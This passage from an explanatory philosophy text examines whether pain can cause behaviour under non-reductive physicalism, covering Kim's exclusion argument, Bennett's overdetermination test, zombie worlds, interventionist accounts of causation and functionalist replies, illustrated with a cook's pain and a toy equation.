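Unlike Georgiev's proof, Kim's argument therefore doesn't depend on the case of the cook without the pain. A non-reductive physicalist who thinks such a cook is impossible can answer Georgiev but so far has no answer to Kim.

Kim's argument doesn't need determinism either, because closure can also be stated for laws that give only probabilities. If the state of the cook's brain and surroundings gave the hand a 90 per cent chance of opening within the next second, the question would be what the pain could add to that chance. Karen Bennett's *Exclusion Again* (2007) and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy both say that the choice of version makes little or no difference.

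### Is the exclusion principle true?

The argument depends mostly on the exclusion principle. In Kim's 2005 wording, no single event can have more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination. The phrase "at a given time" allows for causal chains. If heat fires a nerve and the nerve moves a muscle, both the heat and the nerve signal may be sufficient causes of the movement, one earlier than the other. The pain and its physical base occur together, so this exception doesn't cover them.

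The Internet Encyclopedia points out that if the principle forbids only a second *sufficient* cause, the pain could still be a cause that is not sufficient by itself. Kim rules this out elsewhere with a stricter reading, on which an event that has a sufficient cause has no other cause of any kind at that time.

Kim once called the exclusion principle "virtually an analytic truth", meaning that it is true more or less by definition. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri compare it to the claim that an event has at most one sufficient cause unless it has more than one. But if "overdetermined" means only "having more than one sufficient cause", non-reductive physicalists can agree that human actions are overdetermined, since they already believe that these actions have more than one sufficient cause. For the principle to count against their view, Kim has to mean something more by "overdetermined", and then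 the principle can be false.

The usual example of overdetermination is an execution. In *The Material Mind*, the chapter *The Causal Efficacy of High-Level Properties* describes two marksmen whose bullets reach the victim's heart at the same time and place. Either bullet would have been enough to kill, just as either stone would have been enough to break the window. It would be a remarkable coincidence if every human action were overdetermined in this way.

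Some effects seem to have two causes at once without the causes being independent. Árnadóttir and Crane, in *There is no Exclusion Problem*, give the example of a hammer resting on soft clay. The head of the hammer makes the dent, and so does the hammer, but they are not two independent causes. Kroedel imagines a jury of two whose verdict must be unanimous. Both jurors vote to convict, and both votes cause the defendant to go to jail. This example is less damaging to Kim than the hammer, because his principle is about sufficient causes and neither vote is sufficient without the other.

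Kim could reply by narrowing the exclusion principle to cover only mental and physical causes of the same effect. Kroedel considers this version, and neither the hammer example nor the jury example refutes it. But the narrower principle needs independent support, and the case of pain and C-fibres can't provide it because that is the case in dispute.

### A test for overdetermination

Bennett's reply to Kim is that a pain and its base are not like two marksmen, because the base could not have done its work without the pain. She makes this precise with a test. Two causes overdetermine an effect only if both of these statements are true:

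1. If the first cause had occurred without the second, the effect would still have occurred.
2. If the second cause had occurred without the first, the effect would still have occurred.

Both "if" statements must also describe a possible situation. Philosophers usually count an "if" statement about an impossible situation as true by default, and Bennett does not let a statement pass that way.

| Case | First without second | Second without first | Overdetermined? |
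|---|---|---|---|
| Two marksmen | The victim dies | The victim dies | Yes |
| Two jurors who must agree | No conviction | No conviction | No |
| The hot handle's heat and its colour | The hand burns | The hand does not burn | No |
| One event under two names | Impossible | Impossible | No |

Bennett argues that, whichever physical cause Kim has in mind, a physicalist can reject the claim that the hand would still have let go if the C-fibres had fired without the pain.

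If the physical cause is the whole state of the brain and body, a physicalist thinks it could not occur without the pain. The claim therefore fails the test, just as it does when one event has two names.

If the physical cause is only the firing of the C-fibres, it can occur without pain. Someone could keep the fibres alive in a dish and make them fire, but they would not be connected to a hand, so no hand would let go. The claim is possible but false, as it is for the jurors.

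A dualist cannot say the same. For a dualist, only a law of nature ties the pain to the physical state, so the smallest change that removes the pain is a momentary failure of that law, with every neuron and muscle left as it was. Given closure, the hand would still let go. Dualists also think that the pain could have occurred without the C-fibres, and if the pain is a sufficient cause, the hand would have let go then too. Both statements are therefore true, and the pain and the C-fibres seem to overdetermine the movement, like the two marksmen. Bennett concludes that a dualist must give up closure, give up mental causes of physical events, or accept that actions are systematically overdetermined.

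Kroedel agrees that considering the C-fibres without the pain doesn't help a dualist, but thinks considering the pain without the C-fibres might. In his example, a headache makes someone reach for an aspirin. If the headache had occurred without C-fibre firing, something else would have had to underlie it, such as "x-fibres" implanted in the brain. The easiest way to implant them might not preserve all the connections to the hand, so the hand might not have moved. If that is right, the headache and the C-fibres do not overdetermine the reaching. Kroedel extends this argument to dualists who hold that the laws linking brains to experiences are harder to break than ordinary laws of nature. Bennett would object that a pain which needs the C-fibres to move the hand is not a sufficient cause. Kroedel can accept that, because his version of the problem is about causes in general, and he thinks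 the problem is harder to solve when put in terms of sufficient causes.

Bennett's own solution has a weak point in the case of the dish. It relies on C-fibres needing the same surroundings to produce pain as to move the hand. Her example is a hand that jerks back from a stove, which can happen before any pain is felt. This does not refute her, since her solution concerns only pains that are causes. But it shows that the wiring that moves a hand can differ from the wiring that makes an injury hurt, and her solution requires them to be the same when pain is a cause. A functionalist has reason to expect that they are, since on that view a state is a pain partly because it gets people to let go of things. Other physicalists can appeal to the whole physical state instead, provided they are right that it could not occur without the pain.

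Another explanation of why the pain and its neural base are not like two shooters is that every causal power of the pain is literally one of the powers of the base. If so, the hand gets one push, as the clay gets one push from the hammer and its head. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, discusses this idea, which she finds in the work of Jessica Wilson. She argues that the approach has a drawback as well as advantages.

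### Whether the pain has work of its own

Kim knew that non-reductive physicalists hold that pains depend on brain states, but he thought this dependence made it harder to explain how a pain could cause anything. Two marksmen can each be a full cause of a death because each fires a bullet, whereas a pain that gets all its causal powers from the brain state it depends on seems to contribute nothing of its own.

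Kevin Morris (2023), in *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?*, defends a version of this complaint that does not use the exclusion principle. He concedes that one effect can coherently have both a physical cause and a mental cause that depends on the physical one. He objects that the mental cause is always superfluous. Either marksman's shot was unnecessary for that death, but it had other effects, such as its noise and the path of its bullet. By contrast, every effect of a mental cause, as non-reductive physicalists describe it, has a sufficient physical cause. Morris thinks this violates Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not posit more entities than necessary.

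Bennett concedes much of the point. She says that a dualist can claim that the mind has effects independently of the physical world, and a non-reductive physicalist cannot. In her view this loss follows from physicalism and has nothing to do with the exclusion argument. Nobody who believes that the physical facts settle all the others can also believe in causal powers that, in Kim's phrase, "magically emerge at a higher level". She adds that she has not shown that pains cause anything. She has argued only that if they do, actions need not have two causes in the way that executions can.

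How serious the complaint is depends on how much complexity the extra cause adds. If the pain were an optional addition to the neural state, as dualists think, a world without it would be simpler. But if no creature could be in that neural state without hurting, a theorist who includes the neural state has already included the pain, and gains nothing by leaving it out. Morris accepts that the importance of simplicity is disputed in this second case, and claims only that the argument should depend on how that dispute is settled.

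The idea that the pain needs work "of its own" also assumes that there is a fixed amount of causing to be shared out. Block rejects this assumption. If causes are whatever causal laws connect to their effects, and psychology has such laws as well as neuroscience, then a complete cause at one level does not exclude a complete cause at the other. Kim did tend to think of causing as producing, in the way that a moving ball passes on energy to the one it hits. Many philosophers of science think instead that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect, and interventionists have developed this idea into a detailed reply to Kim.

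Bennett thinks that changing the theory of causation is not enough. Any good theory must imply that the two marksmen overdetermine the death, so it must distinguish their shots from the pain and its base. It can do so only by how the two causes in each case are related. This brings back the question of dependence, and the dispute over whether a dependent cause is a cause worth having.

### Do all causes drain away?

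If a sufficient cause at a lower level always excludes one at a higher level, the argument should apply beyond the mind. The cook's pain supervenes on the state of the neurons, but that state supervenes on the neurons' chemistry, the chemistry on the physics of atoms, and the physics of atoms on elementary particles. By the same reasoning, C-fibres never make a hand open, viruses never make anyone ill, and only elementary particles cause anything.

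Block adds that there may be no lowest level, because every particle may have smaller parts. On Kim's argument, each level would then lose its causal powers to the level below, without end, and nothing would cause anything. In 2003 Block treated the existence of a lowest level as an open question, and noted that the physicist Hans Dehmelt had suggested there is none. Kim recognised the threat in his 1998 book, where he wrote of causal powers draining into a "bottomless pit".

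To show why this is unacceptable, Block imagines a lawyer defending a tobacco company. The lawyer argues that if there is no bottom level, cancer never causes death, and since nobody knows whether there is a bottom level, nobody knows whether the client's product has killed anyone. We may not know whether matter has a bottom level, but we do know that cancer causes death, so something must be wrong with the reasoning that connects them, and Block blames the exclusion principle.

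Block also answers the objection that this is like any other sceptical puzzle. According to the objection, if the world had begun five seconds ago with false records of a longer past, cancer would never have caused a death either, yet nobody rejects medicine for that reason. Block replies that the five-second world is a mere possibility that no one has reason to take seriously, whereas the structure of matter is a live question in physics. People also had good evidence about the causes of disease when educated people believed that matter was infinitely divisible.

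Kim first answers that being in pain and having firing C-fibres belong to the same level, because both are properties of the cook and an atom in the cook's hand has neither. So even if the firing takes over the causal role of the pain, no causal power has passed from the cook to the atoms. Block replies that the cook also has chemical, atomic and elementary-particle properties, so causal power can still drain from one of the cook's properties to the next. Kim grants that a problem remains within the level.

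His second answer is stronger. Many properties of large things are what Kim calls micro-based properties. An object has a micro-based property if it divides completely into parts a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, where each part has a specified property and the parts stand in a specified relation R. Being water, roughly, is being made of molecules in which two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom are bonded together. Such a property can have effects that no single part could have. A two-kilogram pan dents the floor when it falls, which none of its atoms could do alone.

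The pan's weight does not compete with the arrangement of its parts, because weighing two kilograms in that way just is having those parts so arranged. Since the two properties are identical, there is only one cause, and no causal power drains to a lower level. Kim holds that neural properties are like this. A pattern of firing is identical to a certain arrangement of cells, and being a cell of a certain kind is identical to a certain arrangement of molecules. On his view, biological and chemical properties therefore remain causes, however many levels of matter lie below them.

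Block objects that different arrangements often have the same property. Diamond and glass are both rigid, although the atoms of a diamond form a regular crystal and those of glass do not. If rigidity were identical to the diamond's arrangement, glass would not be rigid. Temperature also consists in different things in a gas, a solid and a vacuum. If these properties have no single arrangement to be identical to, Kim cannot use identity to preserve their effects, and they should lose them as pain does.

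Kim usually responds by dividing the property. "Jade" turned out to be a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and a mineralogist who wants reliable laws does better to study each separately. Kim argues that pain in humans and pain in Martians with different wiring are likewise two properties with one name. If sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious, this happens because of how human brains are wired, and there is no reason to expect it of the Martians.

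The response is persuasive for jade but much less persuasive for rigidity. A cyclist who leans makes the bicycle turn partly because the wheels are rigid and obey a law about the motion of rigid bodies. That law applies whatever arrangement of atoms keeps the wheels rigid, so splitting rigidity into two kinds would give physicists two laws with the same content. Dividing a property makes sense when its versions behave differently, so whether pain is more like jade or rigidity depends partly on how alike creatures with different brains turn out to be.

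The drainage objection therefore leaves Kim with a choice. If he allows that rigidity and temperature have effects without being identical to any one arrangement of parts, he has no ground for denying the same of pain. If he instead splits each property into separate kinds, one for each arrangement of parts, human pain might keep its effects, as water does, provided it is identical to some arrangement of neurons. But Kim made such identifications by defining a property by what it does, and he thought that feelings, unlike beliefs, cannot be defined that way. So on his account, as Block describes it, the cook's neurons keep their causal powers but the feeling of pain does not.

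## Can consciousness be removed while the brain stays the same?

Unlike Kim's argument, Georgiev's subtraction depends on case 2, in which the cook's brain is exactly the same but nothing hurts. The subtraction can show what consciousness does only if case 2 is possible, which is the assumption of removability.

### Zombie worlds

The cook in case 2 is what philosophers call a zombie, a physical duplicate without experiences. Georgiev's proof also works for every brain at once, and case 2 then describes a zombie world, a physical duplicate of the whole universe in which nobody feels anything.

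Property dualists think zombies could have existed under different laws of nature, and physicalists deny this. Hardly anyone believes that zombies actually exist.

The best-known argument that zombies are possible, which David Chalmers set out in the 1990s, starts from what people can conceive. It seems someone could describe a zombie world in full detail without a contradiction. Chalmers argues that such a world is therefore possible. If it is, the physical facts do not determine the facts about experience, and physicalism is false. Some physicalists reply that the description hides a contradiction. Others think the description may be consistent even though such a world is impossible. Someone who knew no chemistry could consistently describe a glass of water with no hydrogen in it, but no such glass could exist.

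Interactionists can agree that a physical duplicate of the cook might lack the pain, as in case 2, but they expect the duplicate's hand to behave differently from then on, because one of the causes is missing.

Property dualists and physicalists therefore interpret Georgiev's zero differently. A property dualist who accepts closure thinks cases 1 and 2 are two possible situations, and that the pain makes no physical difference between them. A physicalist thinks there is only one situation, which Georgiev has calculated twice, so the results agree. In the toy calculation, anyone could label the same row of numbers either "conscious" or "not conscious". A physicalist accepts the numbers but denies that the same physical brain could be conscious in one case and not in the other. The subtraction can't settle this disagreement because it starts from the dualist's assumption that both cases are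 possible.

### Weismann's mice

Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2007 that nobody needs case 2 to find out whether a mental state has effects. Baltimore (2010) explains in *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach* that they took their model from the German biologist August Weismann, who wanted to know whether animals pass on characteristics acquired during their lives. Weismann cut off the tails of newborn mice, let them grow up and breed, and found that their young had tails as long as the parents' had been before the operation. He repeated this for many generations with the same result.

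Long-tailed mice usually have long-tailed young because the parent's genes affect both its own tail and its offspring's. To test whether the parent's tail also has an effect, Weismann cut off the tails of mice, which left their genes unchanged, and their offspring's tails did not change. Shapiro and Sober generalize that testing whether X causes Y requires varying X, holding fixed whatever causes both X and Y, and seeing whether Y changes.

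Shapiro and Sober also point out that Weismann did not try to change a tail's length while keeping all its cells and molecules the same. That would have been absurd, since the arrangement of the cells determines the tail's length. They think that people who say pain causes nothing because its neural base produces all the effects are proposing the same kind of absurd experiment.

Under Shapiro and Sober's rule, a fair test of whether the cook's pain causes the letting go would reduce the pain while keeping the handle at the same temperature, since the temperature might cause both. This would also change the neurons. Georgiev's comparison rules out the test for that reason, but Shapiro and Sober consider a change in the neurons part of changing a pain.

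Probabilities show what goes wrong if someone insists on keeping the base fixed. Suppose that a thousand cooks hold warming handles. The brains of 400 of them are in state B, a supervenience base for pain, so all 400 are in pain, and 380 of those let go within a second. The probability of letting go, given B, is 380/400, or 0.95. To find out what the pain adds, one would compare this with the probability of letting go, given B and no pain:

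Pr(lets go | B, no pain) = Pr(lets go, B, no pain) / Pr(B, no pain) = 0/0

No cook is in state B without pain, so the fraction of such cooks who let go is 0/0, which is undefined rather than zero or 0.95. Weismann did not have this problem, because a mouse with the genes for a long tail can lose its tail.

A dualist can accept all of this and still argue that a zombie is possible. If a law of nature links B to pain, then no actual cook is in B without pain, but a cook in a world with different laws might be. The dualist can also use Shapiro and Sober's own rule against them. On the production view, the brain state causes both the pain and the hand's letting go. It is therefore a common cause, like the genes of the mice, and the rule requires the experimenter to hold it fixed. The rule gives the physicalist's answer only if the relation between B and the pain is not causal. Shapiro and Sober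 assume this, as do most people who talk about supervenience, but the production view denies it.

### A state that nobody can remove by itself

Georgiev's toy system shows what removing a state looks like when the state does supervene on the numbers. The equation is

x‴ = −x″ − 4x′ + 5x − x³

with starting values x = 1, x′ = 2 and x″ = 3. In place of the free label "conscious", take the state "x is positive". Many values of x realize it, as many neural states might realize pain. It also has a typical effect. The part of the equation that depends on x itself is 5x − x³. As long as x lies between about −2.24 and 2.24, this part raises x‴ when x is positive and lowers it when x is negative.

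If one sheet says "x is positive" beside the first row and the other says "x is not positive" beside the same row, one of them is wrong. Removing the state requires changing x. The next table lists four starting values, with x′ kept at 2 and x″ at 3.

| Starting x | Is x positive? | 5x − x³ | x‴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 2 | −9 |
| 1 | Yes | 4 | −7 |
| −1 | No | −4 | −15 |
| −2 | No | −2 | −13 |

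Setting x to −1 changes x‴ from −7 to −15, and the two runs diverge. After two steps of 0.1, x′ is 2.45 instead of 2.53 and x″ is about 0.08 instead of 1.58, so the subtraction no longer gives zero.

If pain is related to neurons as "x is positive" is related to x, then case 2 contains the same kind of mistake, and Georgiev's comparison cannot be made. Functionalists think pain is related to neurons in roughly this way. The example does not prove them right, since a dualist will say the feeling of pain is more like a label.

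It also doesn't prove that being positive is a cause. Changing x from 1 to −1 changes its exact value as well as its sign. The table shows that the exact value matters even when the sign stays the same, since moving x from 1 to 2 lowers x‴ from −7 to −9. A sceptic can say that the exact value is the only cause and the sign merely accompanies it.

### Piggybacking on the base

Kim held this sceptical view of pain. He wrote in 2005 that a mental state would have to "ride piggyback" on physical causal chains to cause anything. Baltimore turns the remark into an exact principle. A state with no power to bring about an effect beyond the powers of its supervenience base does not cause that effect, unless the state and the base are the same property. Shapiro and Sober reject this principle because they think applying it requires the impossible test of varying the state while holding the base fixed.

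Baltimore replies that there are other ways to find out whether something makes a contribution of its own. Suppose that a paint's colour makes people anxious, and that the paint also smells. To find out whether the smell adds to the anxiety, an experimenter can put a sheet of glass between the paint and the people, so that the paint keeps its smell but no one can smell it. Biochemists do something similar when they block an enzyme with an inhibitor instead of removing it.

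The method works for paint because colour and smell reach people by different routes. It is hard to see how it could work for pain. If pain is a functional state, anything that stopped the pain from affecting the hand would stop the neurons from affecting it too. Baltimore concedes this. He concludes that Shapiro and Sober need to claim not only that the base guarantees the state, but also that the state depends on its base so closely that nobody could block one without blocking the other. Kim's own understanding of supervenience may already include that much, so needing the stronger claim does little to weaken Shapiro and Sober's argument.

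A stronger reply is that Kim needs no experiment, because he asks only whether someone who accepts closure and supervenience, and who denies that pains are physical properties, can consistently believe that pains move hands. One can often answer such a question by thinking through the theory. If a theory stated that mental states have no powers beyond those of their bases, nobody would need an experiment to find out what it implied. Shapiro and Sober reason this way themselves when they grant, without any experiment, that a functional state has no powers beyond those of its realizer.

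This is a good defence of Kim's method, but it leaves open whether the piggyback principle is true. Baltimore says proving it is beyond the scope of his paper. The toy system shows why someone might doubt it. Being positive has no power over x‴ that the exact value of x lacks, yet "x‴ was above −11 because x was positive" seems to be a good explanation, as long as x stays within the limits given above.

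Baltimore also discusses zombies. If only the laws of nature guarantee that a brain in state B is in pain, then B could occur without pain under different laws, and there may be a fact about what would happen if it did. He adds that Shapiro and Sober can't simply make the guarantee stronger, because Kim counts supervenience that holds under all possible laws as a form of reductionism. Many non-reductive physicalists would dispute that classification, since they hold that zombies are impossible under any laws and that pain is not identical to any one physical property. Baltimore's point therefore counts against those who treat the link between brain states and pain as a law of nature, but it doesn't undermine the physicalist's denial that zombies are possible.

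His last objection, which matters most for what follows, is that an experimenter who reduces the pain also changes its base. If the hand then behaves differently, the experiment has shown that the pain, its base, or both make a difference, but not that the pain itself does.

### Interventions

Shapiro and Sober were relying on a theory of causation that James Woodward developed in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. The theory, called interventionism, starts from the idea that causes are handles. If X causes Y, then changing X in the right way would change Y. Most of the work goes into saying what the right way is. According to Woodward, something is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

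- It causes X.
- It takes control of X, so that X no longer depends on its other causes.
- It affects Y, if at all, only by a route that passes through X.
- It is not correlated with any other cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X.

A barometer shows why these conditions are needed. When the air pressure falls, the needle drops and a storm follows. Turning the needle by hand meets all four conditions, and no storm follows, so the needle does not cause storms. Lowering the whole region's air pressure also lowers the needle, and a storm may follow, but this violates the third condition because the pressure affects the weather independently of the needle.

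X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while the other variables in the set stay fixed.

Shapiro and Sober thought that this theory protected mental causes from Kim. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that it does the opposite. Applied to the cook, the argument runs as follows:

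1. Suppose that the pain causes the motor command that opens the hand. Then some intervention on the pain, with respect to that command, is possible.
2. Such an intervention must not be correlated with any other cause of the command that acts by a route avoiding the pain.
3. The neural base of the pain is a cause of that kind. It causes the command, it is distinct from the pain, and it neither causes the pain nor is caused by it, because supervenience is not causation.
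4. Every change in the pain comes with a change in its base.
5. So no intervention on the pain with respect to the command is possible, and the pain does not cause the command.

The argument involves neither overdetermination nor the exclusion principle. An identity theorist avoids it by rejecting the assumption in step 3 that the pain and its base are distinct.

Baumgartner does not believe the conclusion. He agrees with Shapiro and Sober that scientists, not a definition, should settle whether mental states have physical effects. He thinks anyone who holds this view must give up either Woodward's definitions or the claim that mental states are distinct from what they supervene on.

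One repair would limit the theory to cases in which interventions are possible. Woodward had suggested in 2008 that a causal claim lacks a clear sense if the interventions it requires are impossible. This would block the argument that the pain is idle. But the claim that the pain moved the hand, which non-reductive physicalists want to be true, would also lack a clear sense.

### Making an exception for the base

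Woodward took a different approach in 2011, which Baumgartner reconstructs in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*. An intervention on X may now also affect Y through anything that X supervenes on or that defines X, so the experimenter no longer has to hold those things fixed. On the amended definition, the pain causes the motor command if changing the pain, along with its base, would change the command while the other relevant causes stay the same. This is close to the rule that Shapiro and Sober found in Weismann's work.

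Woodward's reason is that scientists already make the exception. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which helps prevent it. Nobody can raise the total from 180 to 200 while holding one kind at 130 and the other at 50, so it would be silly to demand this before saying anything about the effects of total cholesterol. Similarly, researchers test whether a drug cures a disease by giving it to patients, without trying to hold the drug's chemical structure fixed.

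The effect of raising total cholesterol by 20 depends on how it is raised. Raising it through the low-density kind should make heart disease more likely, and raising it through the high-density kind should make it less likely. The toy system has a similar complication, because making x negative gives an x‴ of −15 if x becomes −1 and −13 if x becomes −2. But the direction of the change is the same in both cases, so "x is positive" is a better handle on the system than total cholesterol is on heart disease. Whether pain is a good handle on behaviour depends on whether different ways of ending it have similar results.

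### Two diagrams, no experiment

Baumgartner accepts that the amended definition makes mental causation possible but objects that it does so without evidence. He compares two accounts of what happens after a decision to act. In both, something causes the decision and its neural base together, and the base sends a signal to the motor cortex, which produces the action.

- The decision is a cause: one arrow runs from the neural base to the signal, and another runs from the decision to the signal.
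- The decision is idle: the only arrow to the signal runs from the neural base.

These two accounts disagree only about a situation in which the decision changes and its base does not. Supervenience makes that situation impossible, so every experiment anyone could perform has the same result on both accounts. But on the amended definition, the decision is a cause whenever the signal changes along with the decision and its base.

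The labels in the toy calculation show how easily a state can pass this test. The rule generates the label "conscious" whenever x″ is above 2. If the rule is unbreakable, nobody can alter the label without altering x″. Lowering x″ from 3 to 1 changes the label to "not conscious" and also changes x‴ from −7 to −5. By the amended definition, the label is a cause of what happens next, although the calculation never uses the label.

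Woodward can answer that if no possible intervention distinguishes the two diagrams, they describe the same causal facts. Baumgartner replies that preferring the diagram with the extra arrow is then only a drawing convention. One could equally adopt a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible, and the diagrams would then show every mental state as having no effects. If the extra arrow is supposed to represent something real, the definition rules out epiphenomenalism by stipulation, and an epiphenomenalist has no reason to accept it.

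He also doubts that the scientific examples support the exception. Total cholesterol is just the sum of the two kinds, so it couldn't have a separate effect that would confuse the results. Researchers who test drugs likewise assume that a drug works through its chemistry. Non-reductive physicalists, as Baumgartner describes them, say that mental states can't be reduced in this way, and some say that mental states have causal powers that their bases lack. In that case, it isn't obvious that an experimenter can ignore the base.

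Baumgartner's objection is convincing against anyone who hopes to *prove* by experiment that a pain has effects in addition to those of its base. It is less damaging to a physicalist who wants only to say that the pain is a cause, and has independent reasons for thinking that the pain is nothing over and above its base. Baumgartner himself says that a general state, such as being red, is nothing over and above its specific shades, so we don't need to hold the shades fixed when testing the effects of red. "x is positive" is a general state of this sort, with the positive values of x as its specific versions, but the label is not. Interventionism therefore gives sensible results for both once we know which is which, but we can't use it to find out which one pain resembles.

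### Loosening the tie between pain and brain

Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, strengthen the interventionist argument before offering a way out of it. Baumgartner's first version relies on closure for its premise that the neural base causes the motor command. Their version does not assume closure. It is also consistent with Woodward's recommendation to test causes only within sets of variables that an experimenter could set independently, so a pain and its base never appear in the same set.

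Suppose that the pain causes some effect E. Then there is an intervention that changes the pain and thereby changes E. Since the pain can't change without its base changing, we can replace the pain with its base in this reasoning, and the base is also a cause of E. By the same reasoning, whatever changed the pain also caused the change in the base. It therefore affects E through the base as well as through the pain, so it was not an intervention on the pain after all, which contradicts the supposition. The argument applies whatever E is, so it would also show that pains do not cause desires. It is also a problem for dualists who accept supervenience.

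Gebharter and Sekatskaya avoid the problem by weakening supervenience. On the usual definition, the state of the brain determines whether the cook is in pain. On their definition, every pain still needs some brain state to realize it, but the brain state may determine only how likely the pain is. They illustrate this with four equally common brain states. The table uses pain and no pain as their two mental states.

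| Brain state | Probability of pain | Share of those in pain | Share of those not in pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| p₂ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| p₃ | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| p₄ | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The last two columns follow from the first. For example, the overall probability of pain is (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.375, and half of that, 0.1875, comes from p₁. Pain and brain state are still connected, since anyone in pain is more likely to be in p₁ than in p₃ and is never in p₄. But an intervention can now switch the pain off while the brain stays in p₂. If E then changes, the pain is a cause of E, and the contradiction disappears.

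This brings back a possibility that physicalists deny. Two cooks could both be in state p₂, identical in every physical respect, while only one of them is in pain. The other would be a zombie with respect to that pain, and this could happen under the actual laws of nature. The probability of letting go in p₂ without pain, which had no value in the case of the thousand cooks, now has one because some cooks are in p₂ without pain. One could in principle compare how often cooks in p₂ let go with and without pain.

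If closure holds, physical causes suffice for the hand's movements, so the two groups behave alike and the pain does nothing to move the hand. If the groups behave differently, closure is false. Gebharter and Sekatskaya accept this, and say that a defender of mental causes may have to choose between closure and pains that move hands. They mention that one could also keep closure and let mental states affect only other mental states. The pain might then cause a desire for cold water without changing the brain. But that desire could not make the cook reach for the tap, since closure also rules out its effects on the arm.

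Gebharter and Sekatskaya support the weaker relation by suggesting that the concept of supervenience could change as the concept of causation did. Philosophers from Aristotle to Descartes thought that causes necessitate their effects, but many now accept causes that only make their effects more likely. The comparison makes the proposal intelligible, but it isn't evidence that physically identical brains ever differ in what they feel. Gebharter and Sekatskaya note that Carl Craver considered the same relation in 2017 and found it conceivable, though neither well motivated nor helpful.

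### A second law for the higher level

A group at the University of Tokyo takes a stricter view than Woodward or Kim's other critics of what a mental cause would have to be. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, prove a short lemma. Write Φ for the detailed state of the brain, W for everything else, and X for a higher-level state that is a function of Φ, so that X = b(Φ). Suppose that X appears in the law for what happens next:

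Φ(t+1), W(t+1) = p(Φ(t), W(t), X(t))

Because X(t) = b(Φ(t)), substituting b(Φ(t)) for X(t) gives a law that contains only Φ(t) and W(t). Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X is epiphenomenal.

The state "x is positive" fails their test even when it appears in the equation. Let s be 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, and write |x| for the size of x without its sign. The toy equation then becomes

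x‴ = −x″ − 4x′ + s(5|x| − |x|³)

With |x| = 1, this gives −7 if s is 1 and −15 if s is −1. But s is a function of x, so going back to the original equation removes it.

The substitution is correct, but it shows only that a description can leave the state out, which is weaker than showing that the state does nothing. Let u = 2x. The lemma makes u epiphenomenal because u is a function of x. But x is also a function of u, namely u/2, so starting with u would make x epiphenomenal by the same reasoning. Avoiding this requires deciding beforehand which quantity is the real cause. The lemma also applies to temperature and acidity, which living cells respond to. Ohmura and colleagues recognise that cells do this, but regard it as a detail of how a system works that has no bearing on epiphenomenalism.

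One proposal is that a higher level has effects of its own only if it follows a law of its own. In this model, the brain contains networks that turn inputs into outputs, and a sequence of symbols specifies an equation that the networks should satisfy. A feedback process then adjusts the neurons so that the networks come closer to satisfying it.

For example, suppose network A multiplies its input by 2 and network B adds 3. If the sequence requires that the order of A and B not matter, an input of 1 gives 8 when B comes first and 5 when A comes first. The error is 3, and the feedback process adjusts one or both networks until the results agree. If the sequence instead requires that using A twice give the same result as using it once, the feedback process adjusts only A. The multiplier 2 and the added number 3 don't determine which requirement applies. An experimenter could therefore change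 the sequence without touching the networks, and the networks would change afterwards. This satisfies Woodward's original conditions, with no exception for the base. A separate law determines how the sequence changes over time, and if the sequence never changed, the lemma would apply again.

The difficulty is that the sequence has to be stored somewhere. In *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) propose that the activity of a further neural circuit changes the sequence, and they say that the whole arrangement, described physically, is an ordinary deterministic system. If Φ includes the circuits that store the sequence, then the sequence is a function of Φ, and by their lemma it is epiphenomenal.

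Ohmura and Kuniyoshi answer that physics describes how states follow one another and contains no causes, so a causal model is a separate kind of description with its own variables and arrows. Interventionists would largely agree. But if substituting into the physical equations does not show that the sequence is causally idle, it does not show that "x is positive" is idle either, which undermines the lemma. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi still have a model of how one part of a brain could set goals for another, but it barely addresses feeling, and they say they are agnostic about phenomenal qualities considered by themselves. A zombie duplicate of the cook would have the same sequence in the same circuits, changing in the same way.

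## How functionalists make room for mental causes

A functionalist can dismiss the zombie cook, because a physical duplicate of the cook also has a state that fills the role of pain and is therefore in pain. Kim's exclusion argument doesn't rely on zombies, so it needs a different answer, which depends on what the functionalist thinks "pain" refers to.

### The role and the state that fills it

In the cook, C-fibre firing fills the causal role by which functionalists define pain. "Pain" might refer to the firing itself, or to the property of having some state that fills the role. "The head chef" is ambiguous in a similar way. If the head chef ruins the sauce, the person who holds the post has ruined it, but holding the post may or may not have had anything to do with it.

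Realizer functionalism, which David Lewis and David Armstrong developed in the 1960s, holds that pain is the state that fills the pain role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* sets out their reasoning. People use the word "pain" for whatever state is typically caused by burns and pinpricks and typically causes winces and groans. Scientists then discover that C-fibre firing has those causes and effects. So pain is C-fibre firing, and it causes the cook's hand to open in whatever way C-fibre firing does.

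This answers Kim, because the pain and the firing are a single cause. One drawback is that a Martian whose silicon state fills the same role doesn't share the cook's state. Lewis accepted this and made pain relative to a population. The cook is in pain by being in the state that fills the role in humans, and the Martian by being in the state that fills it in Martians. The word "pain" then refers to different states in different species, as "the head chef" refers to different people in different restaurants.

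The problem of the soprano also comes back. In *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, Beebee (2017) points out that humans could have evolved so that some other state filled the role of pain, and that state would then have been pain. We can therefore ask whether C-fibre firing opens the hand because it is C-fibre firing or because it fills that role. Lewis's view favours the first answer, since he held that pain events exist but that each is essentially a firing of neurons, and is a pain only because of the role such firings happen to fill.

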